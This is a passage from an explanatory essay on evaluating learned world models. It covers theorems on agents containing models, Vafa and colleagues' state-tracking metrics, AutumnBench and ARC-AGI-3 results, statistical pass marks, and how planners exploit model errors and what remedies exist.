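This shows that the memory must distinguish between the environments only as far as acting requires, which may take a single bit. To derive a model of the transitions, Yamin and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the memory is also good enough to estimate the values of extra "probe" goals, each of which depends only on the next step. A decoder can then approximately recover the local transition probabilities. But the values of such goals are averages over the next state, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion.

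In ForkWorld, a decoder used the agent's memory to predict the next state at the fork. For one type of agent, always guessing the most common result gave an error of 46%, and the decoder reduced it to 17%. For the agents with the highest success rate, 88%, the error fell less, from 47% to 33%. At least in this maze, the best-performing agent's memory was not the most informative about S.

### Information that the agent may not use

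*General agents need world models*, a conference poster by Richens, Abel and colleagues on the same theorems, concludes that there is "no model-free path to AGI". The theorem supports a weaker claim. It applies to an agent's finished policy, however the agent learned it, so it doesn't rule out model-free training. If such training produced a sufficiently capable agent, the agent's policy would contain a model, even if nobody had set out to build one. The theorem does rule out reaching that level of competence while avoiding the difficulty of learning S, so where S is too hard to learn, no method can produce an agent that meets the theorem's premise.

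"Contain" is also more accurate than "need". Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, an engineer who knows S could write a program for the slippery ring that stores, for each of the 32 entries of S, the value of k at which to switch between the two options. Given one of the goals from the proof, the program compares k with the stored number, makes the corresponding first move, and then moves at random. It achieves all of these goals with the best possible probability, and a tester can recover every entry of S from it to within 0.02. But the program never predicts the result of a move, and it can't find the charger.

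This program would fail on most other goals. An agent that succeeded at every goal of depth 101 could hardly work this way, because it would need a separate answer for each of an enormous number of goals, and computing the answers from a model would be far more efficient. A generally capable agent therefore plausibly uses a model, but this argument relies on efficiency, which the theorem doesn't address.

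The opposite error is also possible. If an agent has an accurate L but a poor planner, it fails often, and the procedure may recover little of what it has learned. Examining the agent's internal workings could then reveal more than its choices do.

Success is also hard to use in practice as the criterion for ≈. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible policy, and the tester generally needs S to know how well that policy would do. This was easy in the experiment because Richens and colleagues had generated the environment themselves. In an unfamiliar environment, a tester can count how often the agent succeeds, but a success rate of 30% could mean a poor agent or a difficult goal. The tester can still run the extraction procedure, but can't bound the error without a value for δ.

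## Benchmarks that compare a learned model with its environment

A tester who already knows S can judge a learned model more directly. Most benchmarks therefore use environments that people have designed or fully mapped, such as board games, street networks and simulated planets. Holtman's example of ≈ was a minimum score on a benchmark, but the meaning of such a score depends on what the benchmark compares and who picks the test cases.

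### Next-step accuracy

The simplest test is to give the model a history and check its prediction for the next step. Toshniwal and colleagues (2022) did this for chess, and Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) for Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board. Their models had learned from lists of moves and were not given the board. The tester takes histories from games that weren't in the training data and counts how often the move the model rates most likely is legal. A good model should score close to 100%.

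In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that a model with a perfect score on every possible history, meaning that it allows exactly the legal moves after each one, also allows exactly the legal sequences of any length.

A model can score almost perfectly for making legal moves without having learned anything about the board. Take a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space is a legal move. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, all seven columns have space in 99.3% of the possible positions, so a model that ignores the history and picks a column at random will nearly always make a legal move.

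### Two histories that lead to the same state

Vafa and colleagues base a stricter test on a theorem that Myhill and Nerode proved in the late 1950s. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states in which each move has only one possible result. In the smallest correct description of such an environment, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations.

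Suppose the robot starts in room 1 of the plain ring and has to announce "stop" when it reaches room 4. "Stop" is legal only in room 4, while both moves are legal everywhere. Two clockwise moves and two anticlockwise moves both lead to room 3, so a correct model must allow the same continuations after either history. One clockwise move leads to room 2, which has the same legal next steps as room 3, so a next-step test can't distinguish the two rooms. A two-step continuation can, because "clockwise, stop" is legal from room 3 but not from room 2.

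Some states take much longer to tell apart. In one example from the Connect-4 variant, two boards have the same legal next moves, and the shortest sequence legal on only one of them has four moves. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

The theorem suggests two kinds of error, and Vafa and colleagues measure them separately. In both tests, a model "allows" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

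- **Compression:** The tester picks a state at random and generates two histories that lead to it. The model should allow the same continuations after both. The tester samples 30 continuations that the model allows after one history, and the model fails if it rejects any of them after the other. The score is the share of pairs without a failure. It may be too high, because more samples could reveal more failures.
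- **Distinction:** The tester picks two different states and a history for each. Recall is the share of the shortest continuations separating the two states that also separate them in the model. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that really do separate the states.

The random Connect-4 player gets a perfect compression score because it treats all histories alike, but its recall is zero. A model that treated every history as a new state would have the opposite problem. The true environment scores 1 on all these measures, and Vafa and colleagues don't set a lower pass mark.

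### Taxi routes with detours

They tested the metrics on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them as lists of compass directions. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next direction. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

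| Training routes | Legal next steps | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first model found the shortest route for 97% of the pairs of places it hadn't seen together. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Random mistakes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just random deviations from a correct map.

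They then added random detours to the routes. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the model's chosen direction with another legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The share of valid routes from the first model fell from 99% to 69% with a 1% chance of a detour per step, and to 8% with a 10% chance.

The training routes had about 38 directions on average, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about 68% of routes of that length would have no detour. Almost the same share of routes stayed valid, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

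The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its steps were detours. It had more training data than the others, but that probably isn't the main reason, because the second model had 14 times as much data as the first and handled detours no better. The more likely reason is that random walks contain many bad turns and the steps that follow them, while shortest routes contain no examples of what to do after a wrong turn.

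The same contrast appeared in Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained one model on championship games and another on artificially generated games, and both did similarly well on the older tests. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the model trained on artificial games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, 5% of the championship model's games stayed legal, compared with 97% for the other model. So a model can score almost perfectly on the new metrics if its training data are varied enough.

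The paper also tests language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, and it scored only 0.21 on compression. The best score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. (The paper's text says that no model exceeded 40%, but its table lists this score.) The results are evidence of a gap between solving puzzles and tracking states, but the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are not evidence about current language models.

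### Learning a new task from a few examples

These metrics apply to a finished model doing the task it was trained for. But people often train a large model once and then adapt it to other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore test a model's inductive bias, meaning the assumptions it makes when it learns something new from little data.

Their test works as follows in the ring:

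1. The tester gives each room a random label, 0 or 1.
2. The tester trains the model further on a few histories, each with the label of the room it ends in.
3. The model predicts the labels of new histories.
4. The tester repeats this with many random labellings.

The tester checks whether the labels are consistent instead of counting correct ones, because the examples may not include every room. Histories that end in the same room should always get the same label, and histories that end in different rooms should get the same label only as often as chance predicts. Vafa and colleagues used 100 sets of 100 examples and scaled both scores so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect.

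The test was applied to Othello and to an agent that moves along a line of up to five positions. The table compares two types of network. An "untrained" network started from random settings and learned only from the small labelled sets.

| Network | Line of 5: same state | Line of 5: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
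| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Training on moves helped it considerably on the line. But by these measures, training on Othello games left the transformer no better than a network with no training on the game, and made it worse at telling boards apart.

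Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tend to group states that have the same legal next moves, which neither the training goal nor the next-step test directly penalizes. On the line, the three middle positions all allow the same moves, so a model doesn't need to tell them apart until it has to predict later moves. In Othello, they trained a network further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one.

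Networks with higher scores also did better at learning useful facts about the board, such as which colour has more discs. But the tester has to specify the states in advance. A network that organizes its knowledge in a different but equally effective way gets a low score, and the tester has to guess what that way is.

### Newton's forces and Kepler's ellipses

In the 2025 paper's best-known result, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of 10 million solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (an R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

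The predicted forces were poor. Software that searched for a formula to describe them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. With a simpler learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the software found Newton's law every time.

This comparison could be unfair because nobody could infer a planet's mass from its positions alone, since the mass has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit. To reduce the problem, Vafa and colleagues included two correct forces from each test orbit in the training data for the formula experiment. Only the distance varied within an orbit, but the transformer still didn't recover the law.

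Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the transformer's design caused the failure. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a word in a vocabulary, so before training, neighbouring bins were no more related than any other two. After training, the best linear formula for reading a coordinate from the network's code for its bin had an R² of only 0.86, so a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. Without an accurate position for the planet, the network couldn't accurately calculate its distance from the sun.

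They replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. They also varied how many past positions it could use, and tested which quantities a linear formula could read from its internal activity:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
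| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When the sun's mass is always the same, two successive positions give the planet's location and velocity, which are enough to calculate its motion with Newton's law. With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton. The long-memory network also made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

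A tester who looked only at prediction error would therefore prefer the Keplerian network. For one planet and a fixed sun, that choice does no harm, since Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipses. But if a passing star pulled the planet off course, the old ellipse would be wrong, while Newton's law would still hold. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would handle unfamiliar cases better.

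Their reply explains part of the failure without overturning the 2025 result. They used simpler data, and they looked for the force inside the network instead of repeating the inductive-bias test. Finding the force there doesn't prove that the network would use it in a new task. They also gave the network a memory of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two, which a learner facing unknown physics wouldn't know.

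### Questions about a changed environment

So far, the tester has supplied all the data. An agent that learns by acting also has to decide what to try. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes WorldTest, a test procedure in which the agent makes this decision. The agent first explores an environment with no reward or goal. It knows what type of task will follow but not the details, and it can reset the environment at any time. It decides when to move on to the test, which takes place in a modified version of the environment.

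Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small worlds made of coloured cells on a grid, 17 of them with random events. Some resemble Atari games or puzzles, and others imitate processes such as plant growth. Each world comes with three tasks:

- **Hidden region:** The agent watches a recording in which part of the grid is hidden towards the end, and picks the correct final contents from six options. A correct choice scores 1.
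- **Changed rule:** One rule changes while the agent is acting, and the agent has to name the first step at which the change shows. The exact step, or the one before it, scores 1. Earlier answers score 0, and later ones get partial credit.
- **Planning:** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets. Success scores 1.

The designers choose the hidden regions, the rule changes and the targets, so the test doesn't depend on which actions the agent took. They judge only the agent's answers and actions, so they can compare people with any kind of program.

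Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people and originally tested five language models. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026:

| | All tasks | Hidden region | Changed rule | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference score | 90.2% | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
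| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Random actions | | 16.7% | | 39.9% |

Random actions solved more planning tasks than any of the first five models, although the random agent had up to 1,000 steps for each. The scores for changed rules are also less impressive than they look, because an agent that acted randomly for 1,000 steps and then named the last step as its answer would score at least 16%, about as much as most of the models. Random actions trigger the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time. Under the benchmark's formula, an answer at twice the correct step number earns 0.71, and even an extremely late one earns about 0.2.

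The gap between a typical participant and the models may be smaller than 90% against 40%. About 20 people attempted each task, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores to represent people who were making an effort. On a task scored only as right or wrong, the human score is therefore 1 if just five of the 20 people succeed. Each model had a single attempt. Stronger models have also come out since Opus 4.6.

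### What the agents did while exploring

Resets and doing nothing together made up about a quarter of people's varied actions, but less than 7% for every one of the original models. After a reset, people often repeated nearly the same sequence of actions, which is a good way to isolate the effect of one change. The models did this much less.

In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet explored a world with a single blue cell by pressing arrow keys and clicking. It wrote in its notes that the left key moved the cell right and the other keys moved it left. In the test recording, the cell moved although nobody had pressed anything. Waiting a few steps during exploration could have revealed this. Claude attributed movement to its actions that also happened without them. Holtman described the reverse mistake, in which L ignores the agent's actions.

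Poor coverage explains only part of the low scores. While exploring, Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the rules in the worlds' programs at least once, compared with 92.5% for people, but its score was less than a third of theirs. Warrier and colleagues report that models often identified evidence against a rule they had inferred but still used it.

An agent that had the true program of every world, so that its L was equal to S, still scored below people on all three types of AutumnBench task. Its planner searched only ten steps ahead, and in worlds with random events the agent had to guess which of many possible histories matched the recording. A low score therefore doesn't prove that L is wrong, because the agent also needs to draw the right conclusions from L.

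### Ranking policies in a simulated world

Engineers sometimes want a model only to find out which of several robot policies works best, without running them all on a real robot. To check whether a model is good enough for this, they can run policies both in the model and in reality and compare the success rates. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) showed that scores in its simulated tests correlated with performance on real robots. Engineers can use the same check when the simulator is a learned model that generates video of what the robot would see.

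This resembles proper value equivalence, with the tested policies as the set Π, but a correlation is easier to achieve than equal values. Suppose L gives every move in the slippery ring a failure rate of 0.5 instead of 0.2. From room 1, going anticlockwise is worth 0.91 in L and going clockwise 0.61, while the true values are 0.98 and 0.75. L ranks the two policies correctly, which is enough for choosing between them. But it would give a bad estimate of how often the robot will fail, and it may not rank policies outside the test correctly.

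A language model can also simulate a text game or a website for another program to practise on. The tester can compare each predicted description with the real one, but the scoring has to account for facts that stay the same. If a room has 20 recorded facts and each action changes one of them, a simulator that always predicts "no change" gets 95% of the facts right but misses the effect of every action. Scoring the changed facts separately reveals this failure. Running the same programs in the simulator and the real environment also helps, because a program that needs to open a door can't succeed in a simulator where doors never open.

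### Performance in unknown games

Another way to test an agent is to put it into a game it has never seen and score how well it plays, without asking anything about its model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, does this with interactive games, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the leading AI models all scored below 1%, including Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9% on AutumnBench. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but they show that how capable an agent appears can depend greatly on the choice of test.

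A language model needs a harness to play such a game, which is software that passes information between the model and the game. The agent's L depends on its observational record, and the harness affects how much of that record the model can use, so the learning system under test includes both the harness and the model. The wording of the instructions may matter too. On a subset of 24 AutumnBench tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original instructions and 6% with one of the alternatives, although a difference based on so few tasks is partly chance.

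A near-perfect score in unknown games is strong evidence that an agent can learn what it needs to play them. It is weaker evidence about the rest of S, because a player can win without learning what happens in parts of the game that it never has to visit. To check whether the agent learned about those parts too, a tester could let it finish a game and then change a rule or set a new goal, as in AutumnBench.

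## Choosing the pass mark and knowing what a pass guarantees

A benchmark becomes a criterion for ≈ only when somebody chooses a minimum score. A designer can calculate that minimum from the damage that errors in L would do, or copy it from an existing standard such as human performance. Either way, a model that passes can still fail in use, and a planner makes failure more likely because it tends to select plans that L overrates.

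### Working back from the loss

Suppose the owner of the robot in the slippery ring can bear a regret of 1, where γ = 0.9 and the largest possible value is 10. To find out how accurate L must be, we can run the simulation lemma backwards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight version of the lemma to derive the longest safe planning horizon for a given model error. Rearranged, its condition is

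d ≤ ε/((h − 1)(h − ε)).

Here d is the largest total variation distance between L and S over all state-action pairs, h = 1/(1 − γ) is the planning horizon, and ε is the error we allow in the value of any policy. The agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1.

The regret can be up to twice ε, so keeping it to at most 1 requires an ε of at most 0.5. With a horizon of h = 10 steps, d can then be at most 0.0058, so every failure rate in L must be within about 0.006 of the true one. The counting learner needs about 84,000 tries of each of the eight moves to reach this accuracy with 95% confidence. If the horizon is 100 steps and the owner can again accept a regret of a tenth of the largest possible value, d can be at most 0.0005.

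These limits hold for every task and policy, so they are often much stricter than a particular task requires. With the charger in room 4, for example, the robot in room 1 can tolerate a far larger error. A designer who knows the task can justify a looser pass mark, but has to recalculate it if somebody moves the charger.

The pass mark has to tolerate small reversals, where L ranks two policies the wrong way round. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that when the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, L reverses at least one pair of policies unless it rates all policies the same or ranks them exactly as S does. A tolerance of zero would therefore not leave room for models whose only fault is treating some, but not all, unequal policies as equal, because no such models exist in this setting.

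The same method works for losses outside the reward function. Suppose that in a year a robot makes a million moves, each serious prediction error causes a collision, and the owner can tolerate ten collisions. L may then make a serious error on at most one move in 100,000.

### Thresholds from people and rival systems

Many benchmarks compare models with human scores, as Warrier and colleagues do, or with the best existing model. These standards are easy to find and don't require estimating losses. They make most sense when the new model will replace the people or system that set the standard. For example, a warehouse that can tolerate the accidents its human drivers cause can tolerate the same accidents from robots.

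But equal scores don't guarantee equal losses, because a thousand robots with the same L may all make the same mistake on the same day, while a thousand drivers make different ones. Beating a rival guarantees even less, since a model that cuts the best existing failure rate from 2% to 1% still fails 10,000 times in a million moves.

Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, criticized a similar habit in statistics. Modellers measured the correlation between simulated and historical values and rejected a model if the correlation fell below some threshold of significance, whatever they wanted to use the model for. He based his alternative on the value of information, a concept from decision theory that means how much a person gains by having it when making a decision.

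### Adequacy for purpose

Holtman leaves the definition of ≈ to the application, and Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, describes what an application includes. In her account, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use covers the user, the method and the circumstances. For example, a storm surge model might be adequate for predicting whether the sea will exceed dangerous levels within 48 hours, when trained forecasters run it with their usual method in a climate like today's.

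An agent's method includes its planner, so an L that is adequate when the planner compares ten plans may be inadequate when it compares a million.

The pass mark also depends on the model's purpose. Climate scientists gave less weight, or none, to some models in CMIP6, an international collection of climate models, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) presents this as an example of judging models by their purpose.

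One objection Parker answers is that evaluators often can't tell whether a model is adequate, as with climate models that have to predict long-term changes within a given margin. She suggests looking for an easier purpose that is still useful, such as showing which changes are possible. Similarly, an L that can't predict how long a route will take may still be good enough to choose between two routes.

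Another objection to Parker's view is that it counts an accurate model as inadequate when its user is at fault. On AutumnBench, for example, an agent with the true program of every world still scored below people because of its planner. Parker replies that such a model is inadequate only for that type of use, and that the best fix may be to change the method of using it.

Her view is harder to apply when the people who build a model don't know who will use it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, raises this problem for scientific data, with an example from research on microbes. Developers who release a world model for general use have the same problem, so they can publish its errors, but each user has to set the pass mark.

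Deciding which losses are acceptable is also partly a question of values. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that accommodating such values in scientific assessment probably requires including goals that philosophers have traditionally excluded. The people who built the model may also choose a mark because the model can reach it. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, discuss a hydrologist's proposal to relax a performance criterion to something "more plausible yet still acceptable" when uncertain data make it unreachable, and they ask who decides what is acceptable.

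### Can a model of an open system be verified?

Oreskes and colleagues are better known for the more basic argument that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of proving it true. Many of their examples are models of groundwater, including those used to judge whether a site is safe for nuclear waste.

Proof is possible only in a closed system, where the modeller has established every component independently. The complete check of the tic-tac-toe program worked because the game is a closed system. Natural systems are open. A groundwater model, for example, needs the properties of the rock everywhere, but geologists can measure them in only a few places and have to assume the rest.

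A prediction may fail because the model is wrong or because one of these assumptions is. Correct predictions don't prove that a model is true, since a different model might have made the same predictions, or two errors may have cancelled out. For example, the model that ignored the robot's actions matched every transition in the clockwise robot's record.

Oreskes and colleagues think that successful tests confirm a model by degrees, and that the more numerous and varied these tests are, the more probable it is that the model is flawless. Parker considers even this misleading. Modellers usually know from the start that their model is false in some respects, so it makes little sense to confirm it, and people may trust a "confirmed" model for purposes that nobody has tested. She would test whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose, which it can be even if it is false.

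This is a good answer to the logical argument, because a claim such as "L fails on fewer than one move in 3,000" can be true even if L is false. But the claim is about future moves, and statistics from past moves can support it only if the future moves are like the past ones.

### No failures in 10,000 tests

Suppose L passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test, so the 95% upper limit on L's failure rate is about 0.03%. When there are no failures, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

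A failure rate of 0.03% still allows about 300 failures in a million steps. An owner who can tolerate only one failure in 100,000 steps would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

Tests are often less independent than they look. If the 10,000 steps come from 100 runs of 100 steps, and a run that goes wrong tends to go wrong throughout, the tester has closer to 100 independent tests. The upper limit on failures is then about 3% of runs.

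A good average can also hide a high failure rate in rare situations. Suppose one test in 1,000 takes place near a staircase. About ten of the 10,000 tests are then near the stairs, and passing all ten is still consistent with a failure rate there of up to 26%. The agent could therefore make an error on one in four moves near the stairs and still be within the overall limit of 0.03%.

Counting errors can rank a more harmful model above a less harmful one. A model that makes 300 errors in a million moves, each delaying the robot by one second, scores worse than a model that makes three errors, each of which causes the robot to fall down the stairs. To prevent this, a tester can weight errors by the harm they do, set a separate pass mark for dangerous situations and include more of them in the test, but someone has to identify the dangers in advance.

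### How planning selects overrated plans

All of these limits assume that L is used on cases like those in the test. A planner breaks this assumption because it uses L to compare many plans and chooses the one with the highest predicted value, rather than one at random. That value may be high because the plan is good or because L's prediction is too high.

Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth exactly 0.80, and L's errors in estimating their values are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. A tester who tries plans at random finds no bias. But the planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, and the largest of 1,000 such errors is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so the planner expects its chosen plan to be worth about 0.96. With ten plans, the largest error would average 1.5 standard deviations, and with a million it would average 4.9.

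In this example, all plans are equally good, so only the expectation is wrong. If the plans' true values are also normally distributed, with the same spread as the errors and independent of them, the chosen plan is 2.3 standard deviations better than average and overrated by the same amount. Planning still helps in that case, but it does harm when L greatly overrates some bad plans, because a thorough search is likely to find them.

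### When a longer search makes plans worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in world models released by other researchers. The models predict features of future camera images. The planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, and samples 300 new sequences similar to those 30. It repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, Tian and colleagues ran the planner's current plan in the simulator.

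In the Wall task, the agent has to go through a door into another room. Plans succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Yet the predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking over the 30 rounds. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their real costs. By round 20, this had fallen to 44%, so the planner was choosing mostly by the model's errors.

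The cause was a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on validation data looked normal. When Tian and colleagues trained the model further on corrected positions, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 82%.

In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, because a planner gets credit for a problem if any of its 30 plans solves it. Chance doesn't explain the large fall in success on Wall.

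The agent couldn't have noticed the problem from its own predictions. Given one failing and one successful plan on Wall, the predicted cost identified the failing one 51% of the time, about the same as chance.

### Remedies and their costs

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies. The table shows how often the final plan succeeded when the agent planned only once. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube, and TwoRoom is another navigation task.

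| Remedy | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Stop the search early | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Penalize disagreement among five models | 61% | | |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

Tian and colleagues devised the round-trip check, in which a small network estimates from the predicted states which actions would connect them, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match the estimates. The check added 0.2% to planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube. But in one task where the planner had rarely lost a solved problem, success fell from 67% to 52%, so they recommend the check only for planners that need it.

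A more common remedy is to penalize uncertainty. The designer trains several models on the same record and lowers a plan's predicted value where the models disagree. MOReL, a method from 2020, treats very uncertain transitions as leading to a state with no exit. These penalties require extra training and miss errors that all the models share, such as those from a wrong label. Unlike R-max's optimism, they also keep the agent away from anything unfamiliar, so its record doesn't grow there.

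In robust planning, the agent considers every transition function that is plausible given its record and picks the policy with the best worst case. Suppose the machine that gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks down has survived 100 steps. Its failure rate could still be as high as about 3% per step, by the zero-failure calculation. With γ = 0.99, the machine is worth only about 25 at that rate, so the agent prefers the steady reward worth 60. This is the right choice if the true rate is 1%. But if the machine never breaks, the agent gives up 40 of a possible 100, and it won't choose the machine until the record shows about 440 steps without a breakdown.

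A shorter planning horizon gives errors less time to accumulate. With ε = 0.5, the formula in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* allows these horizons:

| Largest model error d | Safe horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.8 steps |
| 0.001 | 23 steps |
| 0.0001 | 71 steps |

Reducing the model's error to a hundredth allows a horizon only about nine times as long. An agent with a short horizon neglects distant rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away counts for only 12% of its value.

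The agent can also plan again after seeing where its first plan led. On Wall, a planner that stopped each search after ten rounds reached 88% with its second plan, even without the round-trip check. This works only if the agent can undo the first failure, and it can't undo a fall into the cellar.

Finally, a tester can run the planner and compare L with the environment on the states it visits. This resembles actual use much more closely. Tian and colleagues suggest about 50 problems for a first check, but even with no failures in 50 problems, the failure rate could be as high as about 6%. The tester also needs a simulator or an environment where failures do little harm. If the designer retrains L on the results, the planner will find different plans, and the tester has to test those too.

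### Changes in the environment after the test

An environment can also change after L has passed. Hydrologists have returned to sites years after modelling their groundwater to check the models' predictions. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five such studies, in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately, although some models of this kind had matched past data well. Typically, the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not anticipated a change in it, for instance in the climate. Some had also used records too short to show the normal range of conditions.

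An agent can keep testing L after deployment by comparing each prediction with what happens next. If the failure rate was at most 0.03%, it should expect no more than about three failures in 10,000 steps, so 30 failures would be strong evidence of a change. This helps less with rare disasters, because the first failure may already do too much harm.

### Tuning to the test

A pass also means less if the designer has used the test to improve the model. Oreskes and colleagues describe how modellers in hydrology commonly adjust a model to fit one part of the data and then "verify" it on the other part. The second comparison usually turns out badly, so they adjust the model again until it fits. The second part has then become training data, and they have no test left. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy".

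Even a designer who never looks at the failures can get a model to pass by submitting enough of them. A model with a failure rate of 0.03% has a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without an error. If a designer submits 20 such models and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes every test is 64%. To bring this chance back below 5%, each model has to pass 20,000 tests.

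That correction works only if the designer chooses all 20 models before seeing any results. A designer who sees the failed cases can fix them one by one until L passes all 20,000 tests, without changing its failure rate on other cases. The tester then needs cases the designer hasn't seen.
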